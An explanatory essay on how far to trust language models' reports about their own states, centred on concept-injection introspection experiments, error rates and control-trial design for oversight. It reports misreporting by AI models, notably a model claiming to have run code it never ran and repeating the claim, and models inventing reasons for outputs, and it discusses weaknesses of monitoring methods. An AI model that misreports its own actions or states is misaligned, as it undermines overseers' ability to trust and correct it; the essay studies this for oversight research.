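# Interpreting AI Self-Reports That Are Rarely Wrong but Usually Silent

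## Self-reports as a test with two kinds of error

A self-report is a statement that a language model makes about its own internal state, knowledge or conduct, such as "I am not sure of this answer" or "I ran the tests before replying". Chatbots readily make such statements, and the people who supervise them would like to know how far to trust them. Psychologists have studied introspection in humans for over a century and still find it hard to define, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Experimenters who work on language models have an advantage over psychologists because they can put a known state into the model and then ask about it.

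Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted the internal pattern for a word such as "dust" or "poetry" in Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the experiment, noticed and correctly named the planted concept in about one trial in five. In a hundred trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to notice anything. Its reports were rarely wrong but usually missing, and anyone relying on them has to account for errors and omissions separately.

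### Why overseers ask, and why conversation cannot settle the matter

Oversight here means finding out whether a model did something its developers or users did not want. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) lists reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task), deception and sycophancy as hard to detect in a transcript. The usual methods of checking a model from the outside all have weaknesses. A second model that reads the transcript has only what the first model wrote to go on. The chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer, exposes more of the process but appears to be getting harder to monitor as models become more capable. Tools that translate a model's internal numbers into sentences tend to produce made-up details.

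Asking the model is simpler than any of these, and in principle the model can draw on the computation that produced the behaviour, which a reader of the transcript cannot see. Some common practices already assume that models can do this. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that self-critique assumes a model can audit the process behind its output, and that asking for a confidence level assumes it can read its own uncertainty.

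Plain questions often get poor answers, though. In one example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, the open model Qwen3.6-27B claimed to have executed code it never ran, and repeated the claim when the user followed up. An overseer can at least check that claim against a log of the session, but there is no such log for claims about internal states. Language models also learn from text in which people describe their own thinking, so a model can give a fluent account of its "thoughts" even if nothing inside it matches.

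*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. Nobody could spot the mistake from the exchange alone, because the schoolbook method also gives 95.

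A model can give an accurate self-report without examining itself. For example, it can correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design) because it learned the phrase in training. Lindsey therefore requires a report to be grounded as well as accurate. A report is grounded only if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. Conversation cannot test this, because the questioner doesn't see what the model would have answered in another state and has no independent record of which state it was in. Ferrara notes that without such a record, a true report and one that merely sounds true get the same score.

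### Changing the state and leaving the text alone

The remedy is to change the state deliberately while keeping every word of the conversation the same. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for each token and passes the list to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) examined OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers that passes 5,120 numbers per token from one layer to the next.

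Such a list of numbers is a vector, and two vectors of the same length add entry by entry. Lindsey made a vector for a word by recording the activations that followed the request "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average activations for other words. The result roughly represents what is particular to that word's concept. To plant the concept, the experimenter multiplies this vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at one layer while the model works on an unrelated prompt.

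In concept injection, an experimenter multiplies a concept vector by a chosen strength and adds the result to a model's activations at some layer. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the activations are (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), the concept vector is (0.3, 0.4, 0) and the strength is 2. The experimenter adds (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the next layer receives (0.8, −0.2, 0.5) and processes those numbers as it would any others. A control trial uses the same prompt with nothing added. If the model's answers differ systematically between injection and control trials, the addition caused the difference, because the prompt is the same in both.

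A chatbot starts as a base model, which is trained to predict text and continues whatever it reads. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant, including training on example conversations and rewards for good answers. It also shapes what the model says about itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* suggests that self-reports are unreliable partly because standard post-training rewards accurate statements about the outside world but not accurate statements about the model.

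Post-training also seems to be an important reason for the absence of false alarms. The base models that Lindsey tested claimed fairly often to detect an injection when there was none, and none of them reported injections more often when one was present than when it was absent. So it would be a mistake to treat "rarely wrong but usually silent" as a natural property of language models.

### Four outcomes and three rates

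A state is either present or absent, and the model either reports it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts below scale the results for Opus 4.1 to 100 trials with the state present and 100 with it absent.

| | Concept injected (100 trials) | Control, no injection (100 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports an injection | 20 (true positives) | 0 (false positives) |
| Model does not report one | 80 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 (true negatives) |

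Three rates come straight out of the table, and each uses only one column:

- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the state present in which the model reports it. Here it is 20 / (20 + 80), or 20%.
- Specificity is the share of cases with the state absent in which the model does not report it. Here it is 100 / (100 + 0), or 100%.
- The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, or 0 / 100, which is 0%. It measures how often the model reports something that is not there.

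Lindsey counted an injected trial among the 20 successes only if the model said yes before the word had appeared in its answer, named the right concept, and stayed coherent. A trial in which the model noticed something but named the wrong word therefore falls among the 80. The bottom row also includes flat denials and garbled or off-topic replies. This section uses "silence" for all of these failures, though they may have different causes.

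The 20% is also a best case, since it comes from the layer and injection strength at which the model did best. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem in medicine called spectrum bias, in which a study leaves out borderline and mild cases and so makes a test look more accurate than it will be in practice. Internal states in ordinary use do not come at a strength chosen to make them noticeable. The sensitivity in the table is for this model, question and kind of injection, and may be quite different in another setting.

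Neither rate means much without the other. Consider three imaginary models that pay no attention to their activations at all:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always says no | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Says yes at random, one time in five | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (about) | 20% | 100% | 0% |

A model that always answers yes has perfect sensitivity, and one that always answers no has perfect specificity, but neither model's answers carry any information because they don't depend on its state. In practice, one of the eight open models that Ferrara tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same answer to "did anything change" on every trial that could be scored.

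The random model is perhaps the more instructive comparison, since it has the same sensitivity as Opus 4.1. The two differ in the control column. A quick check, which Lindsey uses to compare models, is to subtract the false-positive rate from the sensitivity. All three imaginary models score zero, and Opus 4.1 scores 20 percentage points. That is modest, but it shows that Opus 4.1's yeses are related to the injections.

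Later tests have found the same pattern of many misses and few false alarms. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Google's open model Gemma-3-27B detected and named 34.7% of injected concepts and raised false alarms in 0.3% of 972 trials without an injection (about three trials). But when Ferrara altered several kinds of internal component in the eight open models, none of the models told real changes from sham ones better than chance. Rivera and Africa trained a Qwen2.5-32B model specifically to notice injections, and it reached 95.5% detection with no false positives, according to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). Low sensitivity is common in models without such training, but training can evidently raise it.

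### A yes supports more than a no

In real use, an overseer sees only the model's answer and has to infer from it whether a concept was injected. A yes suggests that one was, since all 20 yeses in the first table came from trials with an injection. The overseer can infer little from a no, because the model gave that answer in 80 of the 100 injection trials as well as in all 100 control trials.

A yes from such a test is therefore much stronger evidence than a no. The model hardly ever produces a yes unless the state is present, but it usually produces a no whether or not the state is present. A no is still weak evidence of absence, since it is a little more common when the state is absent, but an overseer who treats it as an all-clear will miss most cases where the state is present. How much to believe either answer also depends on the base rate, which is how common the state was to begin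 with.

We can't assume that these figures hold for questions such as "Did you cheat on this task?". A planted concept differs from a record of conduct, and a model may have been rewarded for hiding its conduct but was never rewarded for hiding the word "dust". The same four cells apply to the question about cheating, but filling them in requires new tests on cases where the truth is known.

Doctors often use tests that rarely give false positives but miss most cases. One such test looks for the anti-Sm antibody in the blood of people who may have lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. In *High titers of antinuclear antibody and the presence of multiple autoantibodies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2022) compared 148 lupus patients with 1,149 patients who had other conditions. The test had a sensitivity of 16.89% and a specificity of 99.74%, which works out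 to 25 of the lupus patients and 3 of the others testing positive. A negative result alone is therefore not enough to rule out lupus. Li and colleagues conclude that a positive result is good evidence of lupus, but that the test has limited diagnostic value for most patients who test negative.

Medical students learn the rule of thumb that a positive result on a highly specific test rules a disease in. Baeyens and colleagues object that the rule is too simple, because the value of a positive result also depends on the test's sensitivity and on how common the disease is among the people tested. For screening, doctors use a basic test for antinuclear antibodies, a broader group. It was positive in 143 of the same 148 lupus patients, so it missed only five. It was also positive in 215 of the 1,149 others, so a positive result calls for further investigation before anyone makes a diagnosis.

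## The concept-injection experiments

The 20% and 0% figures for Claude Opus 4.1 depend on which vectors Lindsey injected, how the question was worded, and which answers counted as reports, just as a blood test's sensitivity and specificity depend on the laboratory's procedure and its cutoff for a positive result.

### Making and injecting the vectors

Lindsey made concept vectors in two ways. One, which produced the most striking examples, used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For "all caps", Lindsey subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. When Lindsey injected the resulting vector, Opus 4.1 immediately reported what seemed to be an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. Lindsey chose the prompts and injection strengths for these examples by hand, so the examples show that a model can notice an injection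 but not how often it does.

To measure a rate, Lindsey used the "Tell me about [word]" recipe, which treats every word alike, on 50 words, including "trumpets", "sadness", "bread" and "algorithms". Lindsey took the recording at the last token before the reply, when the model is about to start on the subject, and used the average over 100 other words, such as "honey", "glaciers" and "courage", as the baseline. If one of the recorded numbers is 1.4 for "bread" and averages 1.1 across the baseline words, the difference, 0.3, is that entry of the bread vector.

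Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spaced about evenly through the model, always injecting the vector into the layer it came from. Injection at a layer could therefore work poorly because that layer represents the concept poorly, or because later layers make little use of a vector added there.

The injection began at the blank line before the question and continued while the model wrote its answer. A concept vector makes a model more likely to talk about the concept, so the scoring had to allow for the word appearing in the answer even if the model had not noticed anything.

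### The question and the scoring

In each trial, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. After a scripted "Ok." from the model, Lindsey asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. A model guessing from the stated odds would say yes about half the time, so the absence of false alarms can't be explained by the prompt making injections sound rare.

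Lindsey ran 50 trials for every combination of model, layer and strength. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the responses. To succeed, a response had to say yes, name the concept or something closely related, claim to have noticed it before mentioning the word, and be coherent, without invented circumstances.

The rule about order excludes cases where the model may have only read its own output. In one trial, Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, and the model first denied detecting anything. It then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. The final answer was right, but anyone reading the transcript could have inferred it from the odd phrase.

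Under the coherence rule, Lindsey instructs the grader to also fail any response that denies having thoughts or the ability to introspect. If post-training has taught a model to make such denials, it will score badly on this criterion regardless of its activations.

### Four criteria for introspection

The scoring follows from Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness, which has four criteria. Two of them are accuracy, meaning the report is true, and grounding, meaning it depends causally on the state it describes. Comparing injection trials with control trials tests both.

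Lindsey calls the next criterion internality. The state must influence the report inside the model, without passing through words the model has already written. A model does not meet this criterion if it infers that it is thinking about bread from the fact that it has mentioned bread six times. The rule about order is meant to enforce this criterion.

The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating whatever makes it say "love". The model may answer "I am thinking about love" only because "love" was the most likely next word. To meet the criterion, the model must register internally that it has a thought about love, and the report must come from that. Lindsey asks a question that the planted word cannot answer by itself. A tendency to say "bread" does not make the model say "yes", so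 a yes suggests that the model also registers something about its own state.

Lindsey acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that the experiments do not demonstrate such a representation. Researchers also disagree about how much evidence of introspection to require. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts the detection of an internal change as introspection if it meets the four criteria, whereas *Can LLMs Introspect?* requires evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states. An overseer can use accurate, grounded reports without settling that dispute, but the mechanism still matters in practice because a narrow one may work only for planted words.

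### What the models reported

Lindsey tested nine production models, which Anthropic had released to users. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 both had a success rate of roughly 20%, and the others did worse. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 control trials, although a model with an actual false-positive rate of 2% or 3% could also produce that result by chance.

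Success varied with the concept. Lindsey made further sets of 50 vectors for famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 had some success with every category and did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition". Most of the words in the main test name physical things, so a more abstract list might well have produced a higher figure.

Vectors of random numbers had much less effect. Opus 4.1 noticed none of them until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it reported only 9 in 100. A random vector has no correct name, so the model could only detect these nine, whereas the 20% figure also required it to identify the concept. The model evidently reacts to more than the size of the disturbance. Concept vectors with every sign reversed worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4, even though a reversed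 "bread" vector has no obvious meaning. The words the model offered for random and reversed vectors, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern, and Lindsey suspects the model made them up.

False alarms were more common in some of Anthropic's unreleased "helpful-only" models, which often claimed injections on control trials. Helpful-only models start from the same base models as the production versions, but their post-training discourages refusals and puts less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. In its false alarms, the helpful-only Opus 4 named "apple" and "elephant" most often. Yet the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 reported real injections significantly more often than they claimed injections on control trials. Some older production models tended to avoid introspective exercises, and their helpful-only counterparts did better. A production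 model that reports no injection may therefore have some ability that its post-training suppresses.

### Ruling out a push towards yes

Lindsey tested whether concept vectors simply make a model more agreeable or less confident when answering no. Either effect would produce yeses on injection trials and none on control trials, without introspection. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, half about the world ("Do penguins live at the North Pole?") and half about the model ("Do you get tired?"). Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often than usual. Very strong injections made its answers incoherent, but injections at strength 2 did not.

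This is good evidence against a general push towards yes in Opus 4.1. It is weaker evidence against a push that affects only questions where the model is unsure, because most of the 20 questions have well-known answers. Each model also needs its own check. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and found that a general push towards yes accounted for the whole effect. It noted that a model as large as Claude Opus 4 may not have the problem.

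Lindsey also considered whether an injected vector might create an urge to talk about a concept, such as bread, which the model could most easily satisfy by claiming to detect a thought about bread. To test this, Lindsey added a line to the prompt that invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread without claiming to detect anything. The detection rate was 18% over 50 trials, close to the original figure, so the urge to mention the word probably does not explain the claims.

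### Reading the 20%

Lindsey counts any claim of detection on a control trial as a false positive, but counts a claim on an injection trial as a hit only if the model also identifies the concept. The 20 percent hit rate is therefore a minimum for detection alone.

Models can detect injected concepts much more often than they correctly name them. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts and measured detection and identification separately. At its best layer, Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7% of injections and correctly named 12.9%. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% but correctly named no more than 13.9% at any layer. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time. Neither model raised a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for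 Llama).

These percentages exclude garbled and off-topic responses, so they are somewhat higher than Lindsey's method would make them. They also come from other models and can't be used to rescale the figure for Claude, but they show that a strict definition of a hit can miss more than half of a model's detections. The detection rate may be enough for an overseer who will investigate after a yes, but one who intends to act on the model's description of what is there needs the rate of correct identification.

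The uneven scoring also affects Lindsey's comparison of models by sensitivity minus false-positive rate, because only correct identifications count towards sensitivity. A hypothetical model might say yes on 30 of 100 control trials and 50 of 100 injection trials, and name the right concept in 10 of those 50. It would score 50 − 30 = +20 if every yes counted, but 10 − 30 = −20 by Lindsey's method. So although none of the base models scored above zero, some may have said yes more often on injection trials than on control trials.

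The choice of setting, by contrast, tends to inflate the 20% figure. That figure represents ten successes in 50 trials, so it can easily be off by five or six percentage points by chance. Lindsey tried many combinations of layer and strength, and the highest of many noisy results tends to be partly due to luck. The 20% figure is therefore too high as a measure of how often Opus 4.1 identifies an injection across all the settings, though it may still be too low as a measure of how often the model notices one at the best setting.

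### Different questions have different error rates

The zero false positives apply to only one question. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining that anyone might inject a thought, using the layer and strength that had worked best before.

| | "Do you detect an injected thought?" | "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with nothing injected | 0% | 20% |
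| Yes, with a concept injected | at least 20% | 42% |
| Response suggests awareness of the concept | about 20% | 4% (2 of 50) |

With the vaguer question, the same model's specificity fell from 100% to 80%. A yes to this question was just over twice as common with an injection as without one, so it is much weaker evidence of an injection than a yes to the original question. Only two of the 50 responses under injection suggested introspective awareness. In one, the model described grand concert halls or amphitheaters inside its processing after Lindsey injected "amphitheaters".

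Part of the difference probably comes from what the questions mean. "An injected thought" is a specific event, and the experimenter knows whether it happened. "Anything unusual" could cover almost anything, including the oddness of the question, so a yes on a control trial could be a true answer even though nothing was injected. Lindsey explains the shortage of convincing responses by saying that the original prompt prepares the model to detect injections. An overseer who rewords a question has in effect created a new test and needs new control trials to measure its false-positive rate.

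Models report more when the question doesn't allow them to answer no. Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked which word it thought about while reading. In a separate run with the same injection, the model had to repeat the sentence exactly. All the models did well above chance at both tasks, including models that seldom reported an injected thought. Naming the concept is less demanding than detecting an injection, because a higher probability of saying the word is enough to produce the right answer. The result still shows that a concept can be available to a model that would not have volunteered it.

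Another experiment deliberately produced false reports. Lindsey forced the model to answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually replied that it was an accident, which was true. Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the forced word. Opus 4.1 claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes made up a reason. Lindsey also injected an unrelated word as a control. Injecting "bread" after the forced word did not have a similar effect. The model seems to judge what it intended from its earlier activations, so its report is grounded in them but still false, because Lindsey chose the word.

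This effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through Opus 4.1 and absent at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that different introspective abilities rely on different mechanisms. A model's good results on one kind of self-report are therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another.

### How the reports fail

On injection trials at low strengths, the model typically reports that it detects nothing, possibly because the signal is too weak to notice. Weak signals can't explain all the failures, though, because some concepts go undetected at strengths that are sufficient for others.

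In other failures, the injected concept clearly influences the wording of the model's denial. With "ocean" injected, one response read, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey allows that an introspective process may be at work in such cases but masked by something else, such as an impulse to refuse. The mention of the ocean is evidence against the denial. The experimenter can easily spot it because they know which word to look for, but an overseer in ordinary use would not know.

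At high strengths, the injected concept dominates the model's output. When "dust" was injected, the model reported a faint speck of dust, as though it could see one. With "vegetables" it produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and with "poetry" it failed to address the question. Even stronger injections often led to garbled text. Raising the strength therefore helps only up to a point, and Lindsey found no single strength that suited every concept.

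Even a successful report can contain invented details. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", and other responses claimed emotional reactions. The experiment can confirm that the model detected an injection and named the right concept, but not that the rest of the description is accurate.

### Which models others have tested

Lindsey ran these experiments in 2025, as Quanta Magazine reports, before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 or any later model. Concept injection requires access to a model's activations, but people outside Anthropic can only exchange text with Claude. Other researchers have had to use open models, which anyone can download and alter.

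Follow-up studies have tested models of a wide range of sizes. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, and later work covered Gemma-3-27B and the much larger models that Lederman and Mahowald tested. *Latent Introspection* (2026) changed the task by asking the model about an injection into an earlier message and starting its reply with "The answer is", leaving it to complete the sentence with yes or no. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigated the underlying mechanism, which Lindsey had only speculated about.

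Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran existing versions of the experiment on many models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller argues that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. Open models may not be a fair guide to Claude, since Opus 4 and 4.1 stood out even among Anthropic's models. But nobody outside the company can check whether they are different, and Shiller places the burden of showing that they are on the researchers who have access. Lindsey warns that each experiment used only one or a few prompts and that the results may depend heavily on the wording.

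## Checking that positive reports are rarely wrong

Claude Opus 4.1 raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, so its positive reports look trustworthy. But 100 trials is a fairly small sample, and because nothing disturbed the model in those trials, they can't show whether it would mistake some other disturbance for an injection.

### How much a clean record proves

If a model's true false-positive rate is p, the probability that it gives no false positive is 1 − p in one control trial and (1 − p)^n in n independent trials. At a rate of 2%, the probability of no false positives in 100 trials is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

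To see how high the rate could plausibly be, we can look for the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n.

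| Control trials, all without a false alarm | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (Qwen3-235B, Lederman and Mahowald) | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50 (Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald) | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 (Claude Opus 4.1, Lindsey) | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The result for Qwen3-235B is therefore compatible with a false alarm rate of nearly one in ten. Lederman and Mahowald ran 61,575 injection trials on that model but only 30 control trials, so they measured its sensitivity far more precisely than its specificity. An experimenter can create many different injection trials by varying the concept, layer and strength, but control trials with a fixed prompt differ only in the random sampling of the model's output.

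A few false alarms in a long test can be stronger evidence of a low false-alarm rate than none in a short test. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma-3-27B raised about three false alarms in 972 control trials. The same kind of calculation puts the upper bound on its false-alarm rate at about 0.8%, well below the 3% bound for Opus 4.1, which raised none in a shorter test.

Whether a false alarm rate of up to 3% is good enough depends on how often the overseer asks. An overseer who asks in 100,000 sessions a day could get up to 3,000 false alarms daily at that rate, but only 100 at a rate of 0.1%. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 control trials if there are no false alarms, or about 4,700 if there is one.

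### Control trials have to resemble real use

The formula assumes that the control trials are independent draws from the cases the overseer cares about. Running one prompt 3,000 times gives a very good estimate of the false-positive rate for that prompt but little information about the rate for other prompts.

Suppose an overseer runs each of 30 prompts 100 times and sees no false alarms. If false alarms depend mostly on the prompt, these 3,000 trials are effectively a sample of only 30 cases, and the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is closer to 9.5% than to 0.1%. A model that always raised a false alarm on a kind of conversation that makes up one in fifty would pass this test more than half the time, because none of the 30 prompts would be of that kind.

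The wording of the question can greatly affect how often a model wrongly says yes. Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of control trials when Lindsey asked about "anything unusual" instead of an injected thought. Conversations in ordinary use vary much more than that, with long documents, role-play, tool output and users who argue with the model. The best source of control trials is therefore a random sample of the conversations in which the overseer plans to ask the question.

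Finding a sample of cases where the state is absent is simple for injections, since a deployed model has no injected vector unless someone deliberately adds one. It is harder for states that arise by themselves, because someone has to establish case by case that the state was absent, and a mistake can make a true report look like a false alarm.

### A push towards yes

Even a well-measured rate doesn't explain what makes the model answer yes. The simplest alternative to detection is that a concept vector pushes the answer towards yes on any question. Lindsey checked for this by counting yes answers to unrelated questions while injecting vectors, and found no increase. In *Introspection or entropy?*, a post with experiments on open models, Sridharan objects that counting answers can miss a push that affects every question equally.

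The objection rests on how a model chooses a word. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" sets the odds between them. When the difference is 0, the two are equally likely. Each extra point multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7, so the same change in the difference can have a large or tiny effect on how often the model answers "yes", depending on where the difference started.

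Take an imaginary model in which injection adds 4 points to the difference on every question:

| Question | Difference and chance of yes, no injection | Difference and chance of yes, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you detect an injected thought?" | −5 (0.7%) | −1 (27%) |
| "Is the Earth flat?" | −10 (0.005%) | −6 (0.25%) |

This model would have about an even chance of getting through 100 control trials without a false alarm. It would report 27% of injections and say that the Earth is flat in only one in 400 injected trials. An experimenter who counted answers would find high specificity, modest sensitivity and no sign of a general push, even though a general push is the injection's only effect.

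Sridharan therefore measured the logits directly in 14 open models from five families, injecting vectors for 50 nouns at seven layers per model and five strengths. With the same vectors injected, each model had to answer YES or NO first to the question about an injected thought, then to factual questions such as whether the Earth is flat. If models detect injections, the vectors should move the first answer towards yes much more than the factual answers.

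On average they did not. The difference between the two shifts had a mean of +0.013 across the 14 models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. But some models showed large effects, in both directions. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, which is what detection predicts, whereas OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. An overseer who relies on one model therefore needs the result for that model.

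Questions on which a model was very sure of "no" shifted furthest, which suggested that injection makes the model less sure of whatever it would have answered. Sridharan tested this by reversing the questions so that the right answer was yes, such as "Is the Earth round?" and "Was this a control trial?" A simple push towards yes, which turned out not to explain the shifts, would strengthen the answer about the Earth, while a loss of confidence would weaken it.

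The results varied between models. In Qwen-235B, injection moved the answers towards no both when the model was asked whether the trial was a control and when it was asked whether the Earth is round. The first change alone would have looked like detection. Qwen-14B became more inclined to say that an injected trial was a control trial, and Gemma-1B moved towards yes on both kinds of question. The pattern was much clearer when Sridharan plotted each question by the model's initial confidence. Large differences in either direction shrank towards zero.

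Lederman and Mahowald got a different result on factual questions. They read the odds of yes and no from the middle of the network and found that injection raised the odds of yes for the question about injected thoughts but substantially lowered them for questions whose correct answer was clearly no. Neither a general push toward one answer nor a general loss of confidence would produce this pattern. The disagreement with Sridharan is hard to settle because the two experiments differ in their prompts, injection strengths and the point at which they read the model.

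Their other controls were less reassuring. These kept the story about a researcher who can inject things and changed only what the model had to report. At many layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in *another* model about as often as in itself. Even at a layer and strength where this was rare, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

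At those better settings, the model still said yes most often to the question about its own injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains. But a large share of its yes answers at other layers seems to come from a bias toward yes that depends on the prompt. Questions about penguins or a flat Earth would not have revealed this bias. A useful control question has to sound as much like the real one as possible but have a different correct answer.

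The *Latent Introspection* team raised another objection in the comments on Sridharan's post. Sridharan left the vector in place while the model answered, which adds noise to the activations that produce the answer. *Latent Introspection* instead injected the vector into an earlier part of the conversation and switched it off before asking the question. The model can then only react to what the injection left behind, so noise at the moment of answering cannot explain a yes.

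### A reaction to anything unusual

A model could pass all these checks without detecting injections specifically. In a standard experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model that notices only that its state is unusual will score the same as one that can tell injections from other causes of unusual states.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a "gaslight" condition to distinguish detecting an injection from detecting an unusual state. They left the activations alone and steered the model with text, for example by telling it "You are obsessed with X" just before explaining the experiment. The text may well put the model into an unusual state, but nobody has injected anything, so a report of an injection is a false positive.

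They first gave the models the same two options as in the original experiment, an injected thought or nothing. Like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B made a fair number of detections and had very few false positives on empty control trials. Llama did substantially better than Claude. But both models also labelled gaslight trials as injections.

One could defend the models' answers because the text had influenced them, so "nothing" was not quite right either, and no option described what had happened. Singh and colleagues therefore added an option for manipulation through the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B then performed close to chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often. Qwen-3-32B tended to choose "no intervention" and also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation. Gemma-3-27B did fairly well with two options but failed with three.

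*Can LLMs Introspect?* says in its introduction that four open models frequently mistake gaslight trials for injections, but in the detailed results Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention of any kind. The finding still held across different prompt wordings. Whenever a model did well enough on a prompt to reproduce the original result, it failed on that prompt once it had three options.

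Some oddities do not cause false positives. In one version of their experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with an out-of-place word such as "Bread." Neither of their models claimed to detect anything in control trials with this reply and no injection. Opus 4.1 also did not report random vectors as large as the concept vectors it detected, so for Claude at least, a disturbance has to be more than unusual to prompt a report. The gaslight text may be a particularly hard case, because being "obsessed" with a word sounds much like having a thought about it planted in one's mind.

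Singh and colleagues point out that a system could monitor its own states quite well and still fail their test because it had no idea where those states came from. A trivial program could pass the original test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It would detect many injections without representing its own state in any interesting sense. Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two options is not evidence of introspection, and add that researchers could probably train models to tell the two manipulations apart.

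The label matters mainly because it encourages an overseer to generalise. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* observes that the more robust a system's introspection appears, the more we may expect to rely on its testimony about what it feels. If the underlying ability is a sensitivity to odd states, an overseer has little reason to extend that trust from reports of injected thoughts to a model's account of its motives.

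### Detection without knowledge of the content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model's report of an injection and the concept it names come from different processes, although the name seems to confirm the report. On their account, the model detects that something has happened but not what. When it then names the right concept, it does so because the injected vector is still making it more likely to talk about that concept.

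Their first evidence is the wrong guesses. If the model had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should often be close, such as "toast" for "bread". Instead, it gives stock answers. Qwen3-235B's most common wrong guess was "apple", followed by "dog". "Apple" was also the most common wrong answer from Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%. Even with every "apple" removed, Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

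They also found ways to change naming and detection by different amounts. Putting the injected word into the model's scripted reply, so that it had already said "Bread.", raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by at most 11.4. Naming gained more than detection at every layer of both models. Correct naming fell sharply when they stopped the injection at the end of the question, before the model wrote its reply.

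A mismatch test by Sridharan supports the same conclusion. The question named a word, such as "oceans", and the injected vector represented either that word or one with a very different vector, such as "masquerades". A model that could recognise the injected content should lean towards "yes" much more when the word and vector match. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference.

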